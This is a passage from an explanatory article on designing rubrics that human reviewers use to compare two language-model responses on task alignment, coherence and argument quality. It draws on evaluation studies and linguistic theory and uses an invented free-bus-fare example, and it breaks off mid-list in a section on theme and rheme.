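# Designing human evaluation rubrics for comparing two language-model responses on logic, argument and coherence

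## What a comparison rubric contains and what it is for

A comparison rubric is a written guide for reviewers, who read two language-model responses to the same query and decide which is better. This judgement is called a pairwise comparison. The rubric lists the aspects of quality reviewers should compare, explains each one, and sets out the answers they can give.

A rubric for logical quality covers how well the claims in a response are organised, connected and supported, while some other rubrics cover tone, safety or grammar. Reviewers check whether the response answers the question, its parts fit together, the order of its ideas is clear, and it gives reasons for its conclusions.

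The word "rubric" comes from teaching. In the common definition, a rubric lists the criteria for an assignment and describes levels of quality from excellent to poor (repeated in Reddy and Andrade's *A review of rubric use in higher education*, 2010). But in *Assessment rubrics*, Dawson (2017) found that people use the word for everything from teachers' secret scoring sheets to descriptions of quality that students write themselves.

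A comparison rubric does not need levels such as "excellent" and "good", because reviewers only have to say which of the two responses is better, or that they cannot tell.

### Why people compare pairs, and where the verdicts go

Many requests to a language model have no answer that a developer could check automatically. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. Nobody can write a formula that picks the better poem, but a reader can still choose between the two. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

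Another practical advantage of pairs is that reviewers do not need to share a scale. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors type any prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote. The site uses pairwise votes because getting so many people to apply one grading rubric consistently is difficult.

Developers use the verdicts to train reward models. A reward model gives any response a single score, and that score then steers the training of the language model itself. In the usual method, training adjusts the scores until they predict the reviewers' choices. If *a* and *b* are the scores of responses A and B, then:

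probability that a reviewer prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so a high probability does not mean that A is a good response. Verdicts are also relative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the "chosen" response is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

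People also use verdicts to rank models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies the same formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, with one score for each model instead of each response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that visitors cast before they learn the models' names count towards the public ranking.

The third use is to check judge models, which are language models used in place of human reviewers. They are cheap and fast, but a developer needs human verdicts to find out whether they can be trusted. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people and six judge models compared the same 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which answer. The researchers dropped one person who agreed with the others less than the others agreed with each other, and scored every judge model against the remaining five people. *Argument Quality Assessment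 with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people in finer detail, looking separately at an argument's logic, its rhetoric and its dialectic, which roughly means how well it engages with the wider dispute.

A single vote per comparison is enough to rank models, but it doesn't record why the reviewer preferred one response. A reviewer who liked the layout and one who followed the argument can cast the same vote. Scoring each dimension separately makes it possible to distinguish these reasons.

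### An invented example: free buses

The cities, surveys and figures in this example are inventions. The query is "Should our city of 200,000 make its buses free?"

Response A reads:

> Yes, the city should make its buses free, meaning that nobody pays to board. Fares bring in only 8% of the bus budget, so the city can afford to give them up. When one city of a similar size dropped its fares, ridership (the number of trips people take by bus) rose by a third. Congestion will fall. Replacing the 20% of the bus budget that fares now provide is therefore a fair price for fuller buses and clearer roads.

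Response B reads:

> Cities have dropped bus fares for different reasons, and the case for doing so here depends on the aim. Fares cover only a small share of the cost of running the buses, so the budget could absorb the change. Congestion would fall only if drivers switched to the bus. In surveys from three cities with free buses, most new passengers had previously walked or cycled, and about one in ten had driven, so traffic would change little. On balance, the city should keep its fares for now. The answer would change if a local survey found many drivers ready to switch, or if the main aim were to help people on low incomes.

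Response A states its verdict in the first sentence, defines its terms and is easy to scan. But it infers emptier roads from fuller buses without giving a reason, and its figure for fares changes from 8% to 20%. Response B gives its verdict late and doesn't define "farebox recovery", the share of running costs that fares cover. But it explains how free buses could reduce congestion, gives evidence on whether they would, and states the conditions that would change its answer.

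Two careful people could read this pair of responses and choose differently. With a rubric, they would at least have to record where each response was stronger before choosing.

### The parts of a rubric

A dimension is one aspect of quality that reviewers judge separately. Its name alone is not enough to work with. Jeong (2015), writing about language tests, reports criticism that rubrics use vague wording, which different raters then read in different ways. A fuller entry has several parts. For the free-bus query, one entry could look like this:

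- dimension: warrants;
- definition: a warrant is the reason why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion;
- comparison question: which response better explains why free fares would, or would not, reduce congestion?
- good example: the response says which trips free buses would replace, and why that matters for traffic;
- bad example: the response lists the benefits of free buses and then announces that the roads will be clearer;
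- where to look: the sentences just before any claim about congestion;
- answer options: A is better, B is better, or a tie.

The definition keeps the meaning of the dimension the same for every query. The comparison question applies that definition to the query being judged, and the two examples show reviewers what good and bad performance look like on that question. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same format to compare long research reports. Each of its entries has a dimension name, a question, a good example, a bad example and a hint about where to look.

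The answer options need as much care as the questions, because reviewers can only record what the options allow. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can choose "tie" or "both are bad", which separates two equally strong responses from two equally weak ones. Some studies don't allow ties. Reviewers also disagree most often about ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one response. Reviewers who preferred one response mostly preferred the same one.

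The overall verdict follows the dimensions and is a single judgement of which response is better. It is separate because the dimensions may favour different responses, as they do for the free-bus pair. Some designs let the reviewer decide how to weigh the dimensions, while others fix this in advance. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for judging explanations one at a time through a series of yes-or-no questions. An explanation that lacks any one of six basic qualities counts as bad, however strong it is on the other five.

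A designer also has to decide who will use the rubric and who may see it, which are two of the fourteen design elements that Dawson lists. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wanted a rubric simple enough for anyone to apply, and they kept it from the people and models that wrote the explanations.

### Logical quality, truth and style

Logical quality is distinct from factual correctness. A reviewer would have to look up whether ridership really rose by a third in the city that Response A cites, but can see from the response alone that this rise does not by itself show that traffic will fall. Even if free buses would in fact reduce congestion in this city, Response A has given no reason to believe it. Response B's reasoning from its surveys would still be good if the surveys turned out to be wrong.

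Internal contradictions are close to the border between logical and factual errors. If a response gives fares as both 8% and 20% of the same budget, a reviewer knows that at least one figure is false without knowing which.

Style, the other neighbouring quality, covers grammar, word choice, tone and layout. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues divide their qualities into language and content because models sometimes write text that is good only on the surface. They put cohesion, the visible links between sentences, under language, and coherence, whether the ideas fit together, under content. A paragraph full of "therefore" and "moreover" can have strong cohesion even when its ideas have little to do with each other.

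Not every rubric makes these distinctions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) scored long answers on nine criteria, including coherence, completeness, factuality and grammar, and tested which scores best predicted the answers people preferred. Coherence and completeness had the most weight, and factuality had moderate weight. These results are only a rough guide, because software and language models produced the scores and about 70% of the preferences in the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Still, they suggest that people can prefer a coherent answer overall despite its factual errors, which is a good reason to check facts separately.

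*DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level research reports, has 101 rubric items for the quality of a report and a separate procedure for verifying its claims, including those without a citation. The systems it tested wrote reports that had a plausible structure and cited evidence but were weaker in logical completeness.

A rubric should give reviewers a separate place to record factual errors they notice while judging logic. Otherwise, they are likely to record those errors under whichever dimension they are scoring.

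### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements agree, whether from different reviewers or from the same reviewer at different times. Validity is how well a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. Random errors reduce reliability, and systematic errors reduce validity (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

Suppose three reviewers all prefer Response A because its labels make it easy to scan, and would probably do so again next week. Their verdict is fine as a judgement of layout but invalid as a judgement of logical quality, and no one could tell this from their agreement alone.

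Scores on separate items can agree closely without being accurate, as a study of a quite different task shows. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models rated people's depression from conversations, using a questionnaire with several items. The item scores were very consistent with one another, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect). But across models and instructions, this consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well the ratings identified depression. A model can spread one general impression evenly over all the items. When eight rubric dimensions all favour the same response, one general impression could also be the cause.

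Some kinds of consistency were more informative about validity. Models whose ratings stayed stable when the instructions were reworded also tended to give more valid ratings (a correlation of 0.71).

According to Jeong, most studies of teaching agree that rubrics make raters more reliable, but there is concern that a rubric does not automatically make an assessment valid.

The distinction matters most when human verdicts serve as the standard for a judge model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose without having a real view on the content. A judge model's agreement with such choices has no value.

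This worry applies to the results of *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which 288 people chose between pairs of arguments without the option of a tie. Any two participants agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The judge model matched the majority choice in 72.0% of cases. It had evidently picked up a shared preference, but we can't tell from this figure whether people were judging the quality of the arguments or just liked a certain tone.

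### A worked case: rubrics for long research reports

The most detailed rubric for comparing logical quality comes from Zhao and colleagues at Leiden University, Ant Group and CISPA. They built it for "deep research" reports, in which a model searches the web and writes a long analysis of what it finds. Such a report can read well and cite accurate statistics even when its main claims lack support. A reader who has to act on it then cannot follow the reasoning behind its conclusion.

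The rubric measures logical quality by whether a reader can trace, understand and verify the analysis. Each of these criteria forms one layer of the rubric, and the three layers contain eight dimensions in total.

| Layer | Dimension | What reviewers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-logic (trace) | Task alignment and claim clarity | Whether the response takes a clear position on the query, in a prominent place |
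| Macro-logic (trace) | Global coherence | Whether each section serves the main argument, in an order that suits the task |
| Macro-logic (trace) | Internal consistency | Whether numbers, definitions and positions stay the same throughout |
| Expositional logic (understand) | Concept introduction and logical transition | Whether background comes before the main claim, and new terms come with an explanation |
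| Expositional logic (understand) | Local coherence | Whether each sentence or paragraph connects to the one before |
| Structural logic (verify) | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Whether specific, relevant evidence supports the main claims |
| Structural logic (verify) | Warrants and causal reasoning | Whether the response explains why the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Structural logic (verify) | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Whether the response states conditions, uncertainty and exceptions |

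Factual correctness and writing style are outside the rubric.

The queries came from existing research benchmarks and from two question-and-answer sites, Quora in English and Zhihu in Chinese. Four models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the reports: DeepSeek-V3, Claude-4-Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. Four reports on one query make six pairs, so the 262 test queries gave 1,572 pairs for people to label. Of these, 1,170 (nearly three-quarters) came from Zhihu, 300 from Quora and 102 from the benchmarks.

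Zhao and colleagues recruited 25 reviewers with experience of analytical writing. All had at least a master's degree, in fields such as linguistics, philosophy or technical writing, and earned about $28 for each pair of reports. Three reviewers independently judged each pair. They read the query and its background material, then chose A, B or a tie on each dimension in turn and finally overall.

The majority of the three reviewers decided the final label. If all three gave different answers, or their disagreement pointed to a real ambiguity, the pair went to an adjudicator with expertise in logical evaluation. The adjudicator reread both reports, the rubric and the reviewers' reasons, then either chose the better-supported verdict or settled the disputed points against the written criteria. Every pair ended up with a single label, which is convenient for testing judge models but does not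 show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

The project also had a model write the comparison questions for each pair, measured how much the rubric improved agreement, and tested judge models on deliberately altered reports.

All of this evidence comes from long texts. The researchers filtered out queries that a paragraph or two could answer, and they told the models to write at least 3,000 words in English or 6,000 characters in Chinese, in continuous prose without lists or tables. The rubric is untested on short answers, and Zhao and colleagues say that stories and purely persuasive writing would need a different one.

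The eight dimensions can still be applied to the free-bus pair, but the reviewers' results may not apply to it. Each of those responses is about a hundred words long, and the contradictory figures of 8% and 20% are only a few lines apart. In a 3,000-word report, the same contradiction could be several pages apart, and a reviewer would have to remember the first figure to notice the second.

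## Task alignment and global coherence

Task alignment is whether a response takes a clear position on the user's question. Global coherence is whether each part of a response contributes to its main point. A response can have one without the other, as when a well-organised essay argues for something the user never asked about, or a direct answer is surrounded by irrelevant paragraphs.

### What task alignment measures

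Zhao and colleagues consider a response's position prominent if it appears at the beginning or the end. They also ask whether the response stays on topic.

It is easy to confuse task alignment with some neighbouring qualities:

- Helpfulness covers everything that makes a response useful, including correct facts and a suitable tone. A guide to applying for bus subsidies could help a city official a great deal without saying whether the buses should be free.
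- Relevance, in the everyday sense, only requires the content to concern the topic. A history of free buses in other cities is relevant throughout, but it may never reach a verdict.
- Instruction following covers explicit demands, such as a word limit or a table. A response can meet every demand and still leave the question open.

To apply the definition, reviewers need to know what counts as an answer, and linguists have studied this closely.

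### The question under discussion

Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, describes conversation as a game in which people try to establish how things are by raising questions and answering them. The question they are currently pursuing is the "question under discussion". Roberts treats a question as a set of statements, each of which may be true or false:

- a partial answer settles whether at least one of the statements is true, given what the speakers already take for granted;
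- a complete answer settles all of them.

Suppose a user asks which of two bus routes should be free, the airport route or the hospital route. The statements "the airport route should be free" and "the hospital route should be free" can each be true or false, so there are four complete answers: both routes, only the airport route, only the hospital route, or neither. "Not the airport route" is a partial answer because it rules out two of the four.

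A yes-or-no question contains only one statement, so any answer to it is complete. Response B to the free-bus query begins by saying that the case "depends on the aim", but it settles the question only later, with "the city should keep its fares for now".

Shared assumptions matter most for conditional answers. If an official knows the city's aim, "Yes if you want to help people on low incomes, no if you want to cut traffic" is a sufficient answer. "Yes, if the benefits outweigh the costs" is not, because the official wanted to find out whether they do.

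Roberts also explains how a passage can belong in a response without answering the query directly. People often divide a large question into smaller ones, and Roberts calls such a plan a strategy of inquiry. Response B implicitly raises two smaller questions, whether the budget could absorb the change and whether traffic would fall.

Neither of these smaller questions settles the policy alone. Roberts discusses a similar case, in which people wonder what seafood John will eat and then ask whether he is allergic to clams. Even if he isn't, he may still not eat clams. Roberts connects the two questions with an unspoken one about what reasons John would have for not eating them. For the buses, the unspoken question is what reasons the city has for and against dropping its fares. If a reviewer can't find such a question to connect a passage to the query, the response has drifted.

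Under Roberts's definition, any verdict counts as an answer, even one that is hard to find because it appears in the middle of the seventh page. Task alignment is stricter because it also requires the verdict to be clear and prominent.

### Four hard cases

A response may give a good answer to a question slightly different from the one asked. To catch this, the reviewer can write down the question that the response answers and compare it with the query. Suppose a response shows, with evidence from a dozen cities, that free fares attract passengers. It answers "Do free buses raise ridership?", which gives the official one reason but no verdict. On task alignment, it should lose to a response that gives a verdict, even a poorly argued one. The poor argument counts against that response on other dimensions.

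Some responses reject the question's premise. Someone who asks "Why did free buses end congestion in our city?" assumes that congestion ended. In Roberts's account, people stop pursuing a question once they have answered it or found that they cannot answer it. A response therefore deals with the query if it explains why the question has no answer as it stands, but not if it simply refuses to answer. The explanation is better still if it also describes what happened to traffic.

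Writing this rule into the rubric is safer than relying on the theory. *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that Roberts's account makes false predictions about some utterances because it requires every acceptable utterance to answer the question under discussion. Reviewers should record separately whether the premise is false, since that is a factual matter.

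A query may also have two reasonable readings. "Are free buses worth it?" could be about the city's budget or about passengers' lives. A response can choose one reading and say so, answer both, or ask the user which one they meant. Roberts counts a clarifying question as a proper move in the conversation, but it doesn't yet answer the query. A reviewer who compares single responses can't see how the conversation would have continued.

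Reviewers will often compare two responses where one covers more readings of the question than the other. *DiscoTrace* (Srikanth, Boyd-Graber and Rudinger, 2026) compared language models' answers with those of nine human communities and found that models systematically address readings that people choose to leave out. A response should not win just because it covers more readings, since the user needs a clear position on the one they probably meant. If the rubric doesn't list the acceptable readings, reviewers may disagree only because they read the query differently. Even when the query is clear, people can differ over what a reply is doing. *Did they answer?* (2021) collects English conversations with several readers' interpretations of each speaker's acts and intentions, and treats more than one interpretation as valid.

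The last case is a verdict at the end, as in Response B. Zhao and colleagues accept the end as a prominent place. Roberts expects cooperative speakers to answer as soon as they can, but also allows them to work through smaller questions first. In a hundred-word response, a late verdict delays the reader by a few seconds, so Response A's early verdict gives it only a slight advantage. In a 3,000-word report, the reader can still skip to the conclusion, but a verdict in the middle is much harder to find.

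### Should a missing answer decide the comparison?

A designer could make task alignment decisive, so that a response that fails it loses the comparison regardless of its other strengths. The main argument for this is that the other dimensions depend on task alignment. Reviewers judge global coherence by how well each part serves the main claim, and they judge evidence by how well it supports that claim. If the claim answers the wrong question, a response can do well on both and still be no use to the person who asked. Without this rule, such a response could win because its scores on the other dimensions outweigh its failure on task alignment.

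The argument against it is that task alignment is often a matter of degree. A response may answer half of a two-part question, or give a clear verdict and then drift off topic. A user may also learn more from a careful discussion that reaches no verdict than from a bare "yes".

Reviewers also make mistakes, and if task alignment decides the overall verdict, every mistake on it carries over into that verdict. Zhao and colleagues had three trained reviewers judge 200 pairs of reports and measured their agreement with kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On task alignment, kappa was 0.68 with general criteria and 0.71 with criteria written for each pair. That is good agreement, but reviewers still differed on a fair number of pairs.

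A narrow rule meets most of these objections. A response would lose outright only if it neither gives even a partial answer nor explains why an answer is impossible, while the other response does at least one of these. In every other case, task alignment would count as one dimension among several. Neither free-bus response would lose outright, because both reach a verdict.

### What global coherence measures

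The RST site's *Introduction to RST*, a guide to a theory of how texts are organised, describes a text as coherent if every part has a plausible reason for being there that readers can see, and nothing seems to be missing.

Global coherence mainly concerns whether each part of a response has a reason to be there. Reviewers need to take more care in classifying gaps, which can belong to different dimensions. A response that promises to discuss three options but discusses only two has a fault in its organisation. If a response argues that fuller buses will mean clearer roads without explaining the connection, reviewers should record the gap as a missing warrant.

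Reviewers can test global coherence by giving each paragraph a job:

1. Write the main claim of the response in one sentence.
2. Next to each paragraph, write its job in a few words, such as "shows that the city can afford it".
3. Link each job to the main claim, or to another paragraph that serves the main claim.
4. Mark any paragraph that has no job, or that only repeats the job of another.

The free-bus responses are so short that each sentence can stand in for a paragraph.

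| Sentence | Job in Response A | Job in Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the verdict and defines "free" | Says that the answer depends on the aim |
| 2 | Shows that the city can afford it | Concedes that the budget is no obstacle |
| 3 | Gives evidence that more people would ride | Says what would have to happen for traffic to fall |
| 4 | Claims another benefit, less congestion | Gives evidence that this is unlikely |
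| 5 | Weighs the cost against the benefits | Gives the verdict |
| 6 | (no sixth sentence) | Says what would change the verdict |

Every sentence in both responses serves a purpose, so a tie on global coherence would be reasonable. Response A's contradiction about fares and its failure to explain why congestion would fall are serious faults, but they don't concern organisation.

The test is whether a sentence has a job in the response, because a sentence can be useful without supporting the verdict. The second sentence of Response B gives a point in favour of free buses, although the verdict is against them. Conceding that point makes the verdict easier to trust. A sentence saying that many cities are replacing diesel buses with electric ones would be about buses but would have no job in either response.

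### Rhetorical structure theory

The paragraph-job test is a simplified version of rhetorical structure theory (RST), which the RST site explains. Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen began work on the theory in about 1983. Their team wanted computers to write text, but they found no account of how texts are organised that was detailed enough to guide a programmer. *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) gave the theory its standard form.

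RST divides a text into short units and describes the relations between them. In most relations, one unit, the nucleus, is more important to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. In the "evidence" relation, for example, the nucleus is a claim and the satellite is information meant to make the reader more willing to believe it. A unit and its satellites can together support a larger unit, and so on until the whole text forms a tree.

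For Response B, one possible tree looks like this, with each satellite indented under its nucleus:

- Sentence 5 (the nucleus of the whole response): the city should keep its fares for now
  - Sentence 1, preparation: the case depends on the aim
  - Sentence 2, concession: the budget could absorb the change
  - Sentence 4, evidence: few new passengers had driven, so traffic would change little
    - Sentence 3, background: congestion falls only if drivers switch
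  - Sentence 6, "otherwise": a local survey or a different aim would change the answer

"Otherwise" is RST's name for a relation in which the nucleus holds only as long as some other situation does not arise.

Another careful reader could take the first sentence, "the case for doing so here depends on the aim", as the main point. Sentences 5 and 6 would then spell out what the city should do under different aims. In this second tree, Response B is an answer that depends on the user's aim, rather than a "no" with conditions. The two readers could give it different marks for task alignment even though they agree on what every sentence means.

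RST allows for such differences. The person who draws the tree records what they find plausible about the writer's intentions, which writers rarely state. According to the RST site, a text can have more than one analysis, either because it is ambiguous or because a combination of analyses describes it best.

Relations can also overlap. In Response B, drivers' habits cause traffic to stay the same and also give the reader a reason to believe that it will. One reader may label the link as cause and another as evidence. Moore and Pollack argued that RST needs more than one level of analysis.

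Building a full tree also takes a lot of work. The RST site's small diagram of a five-part text about Darwin's work as a geologist represents about 16 separate claims about what the writer intended. In *Discourse Analysis via Questions and Answers*, Ko, Wu and colleagues (2022) say that schemes with long lists of relations are too demanding for people without training. In their method, people treat each sentence as the answer to a question raised earlier in the text, and write that question in their own words. Reviewers who struggle to say what a paragraph is for can likewise ask which question raised earlier it answers.

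These methods suit finished answers better than the working notes that some models write before answering. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) points out that models often check their own earlier steps in these notes, which rarely happens in a well-organised article, and that existing schemes do not represent such checks well.

### How consistently people judge coherence

In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, Lai and Tetreault (2018) collected ratings for 4,800 everyday texts of 100 to 300 words. The texts came in equal numbers from answers on a Yahoo forum, emails from Hillary Clinton's office, emails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews. Three experts and five online workers rated each text as low, medium or high in coherence. The instructions described a coherent text as easy to understand, well organised, and free of details that do not support the main point.

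Agreement was low, even among the experts, who had practised and received feedback. Their kappa ranged from 0.18 on the Yelp reviews to 0.39 on the forum answers, and the online workers' kappa never rose above 0.16. The workers also rated about 40% of the texts "medium", roughly twice the share in the experts' combined ratings. Lai and Tetreault suggest that people with less training may pick the middle option because it feels safe. Raters comparing two responses could choose a tie for the same reason.

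The instructions may be part of the problem, because they combine ease of reading, organisation and unnecessary detail in one rating, and Lai and Tetreault deliberately gave the experts no detailed rubric.

*CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) tested a more structured procedure on 500 short stories by GPT-3, an early large language model. At least two of the seven trained workers rated each story. In the whole-text method, they read a story and gave it a single score. In the sentence-by-sentence method, they saw one new sentence at a time, said whether it was coherent with the story so far, and chose reasons from a list if it was not. After the last sentence, they scored the whole story.

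The sentence-by-sentence method raised kappa from 0.69 to 0.83. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) describes both this collection and Lai and Tetreault's as widely used in coherence research.

| Study | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tetreault, online workers | Coherence of one everyday text | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Lai and Tetreault, experts | Coherence of one everyday text | 0.18 to 0.39 |
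| Maimon and Tsarfaty, whole text | Coherence of one story | 0.69 |
| Maimon and Tsarfaty, sentence by sentence | Coherence of one story | 0.83 |
| Zhao and colleagues, general criteria | Which of two reports has better global coherence | 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues, pair-specific criteria | Which of two reports has better global coherence | 0.72 |

The rows are not directly comparable because their texts, scales and versions of kappa differ. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that Maimon and Tsarfaty used on the same stories.

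Their result still does not justify judging global coherence one sentence at a time. A reader who has not seen the end of Response B cannot know that its second sentence is a concession, because the verdict comes three sentences later. According to *ReasoningFlow*, well-organised texts often contain parts that depend on later ones. Judging sentence by sentence is better suited to local coherence, which is about whether each sentence connects to the one before. For global coherence, reviewers should read the whole response before deciding what role each sentence plays.

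The reasons on Maimon and Tsarfaty's list fell into groups, including cohesion (a sentence does not connect to earlier ones) and relevance (it has nothing to do with the title or the story). Raters agreed least on relevance, the group closest to a paragraph without a job, with a kappa of 0.69 against 0.87 for cohesion. Relevance problems also had a weaker correlation with the final score (−0.44, against −0.81 for cohesion), though this may be partly because they were rarer. Even so, people who give a general coherence score seem to react more to awkward connections than to material that does not belong. The paragraph-job test makes them look for such material directly.

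### Does a fixed order measure coherence or convention?

For an analysis, Zhao and colleagues suggest the order background, problem, analysis and conclusion. For a comparison, they suggest comparison, evaluation and conclusion.

A familiar order helps readers because they know where to look for the conclusion and read the background before they need it. In a report of several thousand words, this can save a lot of searching.

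Writers organise good answers in many ways. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) found that people structure long answers with opening outlines, real and invented examples, and summaries. It also found the structure of model answers deficient, but the models it studied are now several generations old. In the more recent DiscoTrace study, the nine communities it examined preferred different ways of building an answer. Models showed no such variety, even when instructed to follow a particular community's guidelines. A rubric that rewards one order could favour the models' usual pattern over an equally clear answer from a person.

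Raters' standards also vary with the kind of text. Lai and Tetreault worried that a business email would seem more coherent to someone who had just read rambling forum posts, so they told the experts to judge each text by the standards for that kind of text.

In the free-bus pair, Response A opens with its conclusion, while Response B moves from background through analysis to a conclusion. A reviewer who applied the four-part order strictly would prefer Response B on global coherence, even though every sentence in Response A has a clear purpose. The same reviewer might already have preferred Response A on task alignment because its conclusion comes first. The position of the conclusion would then count twice, in opposite directions, so it is simpler to count it only under task alignment.

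Visible structure can also mislead evaluators. When Zhao and colleagues added headings, numbering and signposts to reports without changing the claims or their order, judge models sometimes preferred the altered versions.

Reviewers can separate coherence from convention by imagining a passage in a different place. If the definition of "free" in Response A came last, readers wouldn't know until the end what the city was being advised to do, so its position matters. Moving the sentence about the budget after the one about ridership wouldn't change the role of either. A preference between those two orders is only convention, and reviewers should record a tie.

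## Given-new order and local coherence

A response can be hard to follow even when every part of it serves a purpose. It may use a term the reader doesn't know, or move to a new point without showing how it relates to the last one. Two rubric dimensions cover these faults. Concept introduction measures whether a response prepares the reader for each new term or assumption, and local coherence measures whether each sentence or paragraph connects in meaning to the one before it.

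Both dimensions rest on the same idea, which is that people understand new information by attaching it to something they already know.

### Given and new information

*Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977) describes an unspoken agreement between speakers and listeners. The speaker presents some information as given, meaning that the listener already knows and accepts it, and the rest as new. In "It was the mayor who cancelled the 14 bus", the given information is that somebody cancelled the bus, and the new information is that the mayor did it.

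A simple way to separate the two is to find the question the sentence answers. Here the question is "Who cancelled the 14 bus?", which assumes that somebody did.

According to Clark and Haviland, listeners deal with such a sentence in three steps:

1. They separate the given information from the new.
2. They search their memory for something that matches the given information, called its antecedent.
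3. They attach the new information to the antecedent.

This would explain why given information usually comes first in English. A listener who hears the new information first has to remember it until they know what it relates to. Writers seem to find this order natural too. Bock and Irwin (1980), in *Syntactic Effects of Information Availability in Sentence Production*, found that people tended to put information with an antecedent earlier in their sentences, especially when they could repeat the same word.

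If the second step fails, the listener can often build a bridge by inferring a link that the speaker left out. Haviland and Clark tested in 1974 whether bridging takes extra time. People read a context sentence, pressed a button, read a second sentence and pressed another button when they felt they had understood it. The times below are averages for the second sentence for each type of passage.

| Experiment | Context sentence (example) | Second sentence (example) | Time (milliseconds) |
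|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horace got some beer out of the car | The beer was warm | 835 |
| 1 | Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car | The beer was warm | 1,016 |
| 2 | Horace got some beer out of the trunk | The beer was warm | 1,031 |
| 2 | Horace was especially fond of beer | The beer was warm | 1,168 |
| 3 | Last Christmas Larry became absolutely smashed | This Christmas he got drunk again | 1,323 |
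| 3 | Last Christmas Larry went to a lot of parties | (the same sentence) | 1,397 |
| 3 | Last Christmas Larry couldn't stay sober | (the same sentence) | 1,388 |

In the first experiment, readers took about 180 milliseconds longer when they had to infer that the picnic supplies included beer. But the faster passages also repeated the word "beer", and repetition alone might have sped readers up. The second experiment ruled out repetition as the only explanation. "Horace was especially fond of beer" contains the word but doesn't mention any particular beer that could be warm, and readers were still slower. A response can likewise repeat a term from the query many times without telling the reader what it refers to.

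These experiments show that readers need more effort when a link is missing. They don't show that readers misunderstand, because the delays were under a fifth of a second and all the passages made sense. Clark and Haviland add that conversation would be tedious if people stated every link. Reviewers should therefore expect readers to make some inferences and not count each one as a fault.

The distance between a term and its antecedent also affects how quickly readers understand a sentence. *In search of referents for nouns and pronouns* (Clark and Sengul, 1979) reports that people understood a sentence faster when the text had mentioned its subject matter one sentence earlier rather than two or three. A long report may therefore need to repeat a definition briefly when the term reappears several pages later.

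Readers also check given information less carefully. Clark and Haviland describe an experiment by Hornby (1974) in which people heard a sentence, saw a picture for a twentieth of a second and judged whether the sentence was true of it. If the picture showed a girl petting a cat, "It is the boy who is petting the cat" had an error in its new information, and "It is the girl who is petting the dog" had an error in its given information. People missed 39% of the errors in new information and 72% of the errors in given information. The difference would probably be smaller if people had more time to look, and the instruction to judge truth drew their attention to the new information.

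Response A to the free-bus query has an error in this position. The phrase "the 20% of the bus budget that fares now provide" presents the figure as something the reader already knows, but the response gave it as 8% three sentences earlier. Reviewers should read such phrases as carefully as direct claims.

### Degrees of familiarity

In *Toward a taxonomy of given-new information*, Prince (1981) replaced the division into given and new with several classes. The main ones are below, from most to least familiar, with invented examples.

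| Class | The reader's position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evoked | The text has already mentioned the item, or it is present in the situation | The city bought a bus. **It** is electric. |
| Unused | The reader knows the item but was not thinking about it | **London** has thousands of buses. |
| Inferable | The reader can work out the item from something else in the text | The bus stopped and **the driver** got out. |
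| Brand-new | The reader has no knowledge of the item | The city has appointed **a fares adviser**. |

A writer can make a brand-new item easier to place by tying it to something familiar. *Information Structure and Common Ground* (Kruijff-Korbayová, 2004) gives the example "a person that works at Penn", which is more informative than "a person" to anyone who knows the university. Response A does this with "one city of a similar size", which ties the new city to the size of the user's city, already given in the query.

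Inferable items are the hardest for reviewers to judge. In an example from the teaching notes *Information Structure*, readers have no trouble with "The bell rang" if Ann was in her flat, because flats have doorbells, but they wonder which bell it was if she was in the city.

Readers also accept some facts that the text hasn't introduced, without noticing. *Basic Notions of Information Structure* gives the example of a person who explains that they had to take their cat to the vet without first saying that they have a cat. The same sentence sounds odd if the animal is a gorilla. Reviewers can test an unexplained item by asking whether its existence would surprise the reader. A city official reading a response about buses would accept "the transport department", but would be surprised by "the fare-free trial" if nobody had told them about a trial.

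Some linguists think this work stretches the word "given" too far. Brown, in *Prosodic Structure and the Given/New Distinction*, points out that Michael Halliday originally used the term for information that speakers mark as given by their intonation. Later researchers extended it to almost anything a listener could be expected to know. Brown recorded 12 pairs of students as one student in each pair described a diagram for the other to draw. When speakers first mentioned something inferable, such as a corner of a triangle, they usually stressed it, much as they stressed brand-new items.

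This is a good reason not to treat inferable items as fully familiar. But reviewers of written responses can't hear intonation, so Prince's classes are more useful to them than Halliday's original distinction.

### Three ways to continue

The Czech linguist František Daneš studied how information develops over several sentences in *Functional Sentence Perspective and the Organization of the Text* (1974). Daneš called the starting point of a sentence its theme and what the sentence says about it the rheme. The theme is often given information, and there are three main ways to choose the next one:

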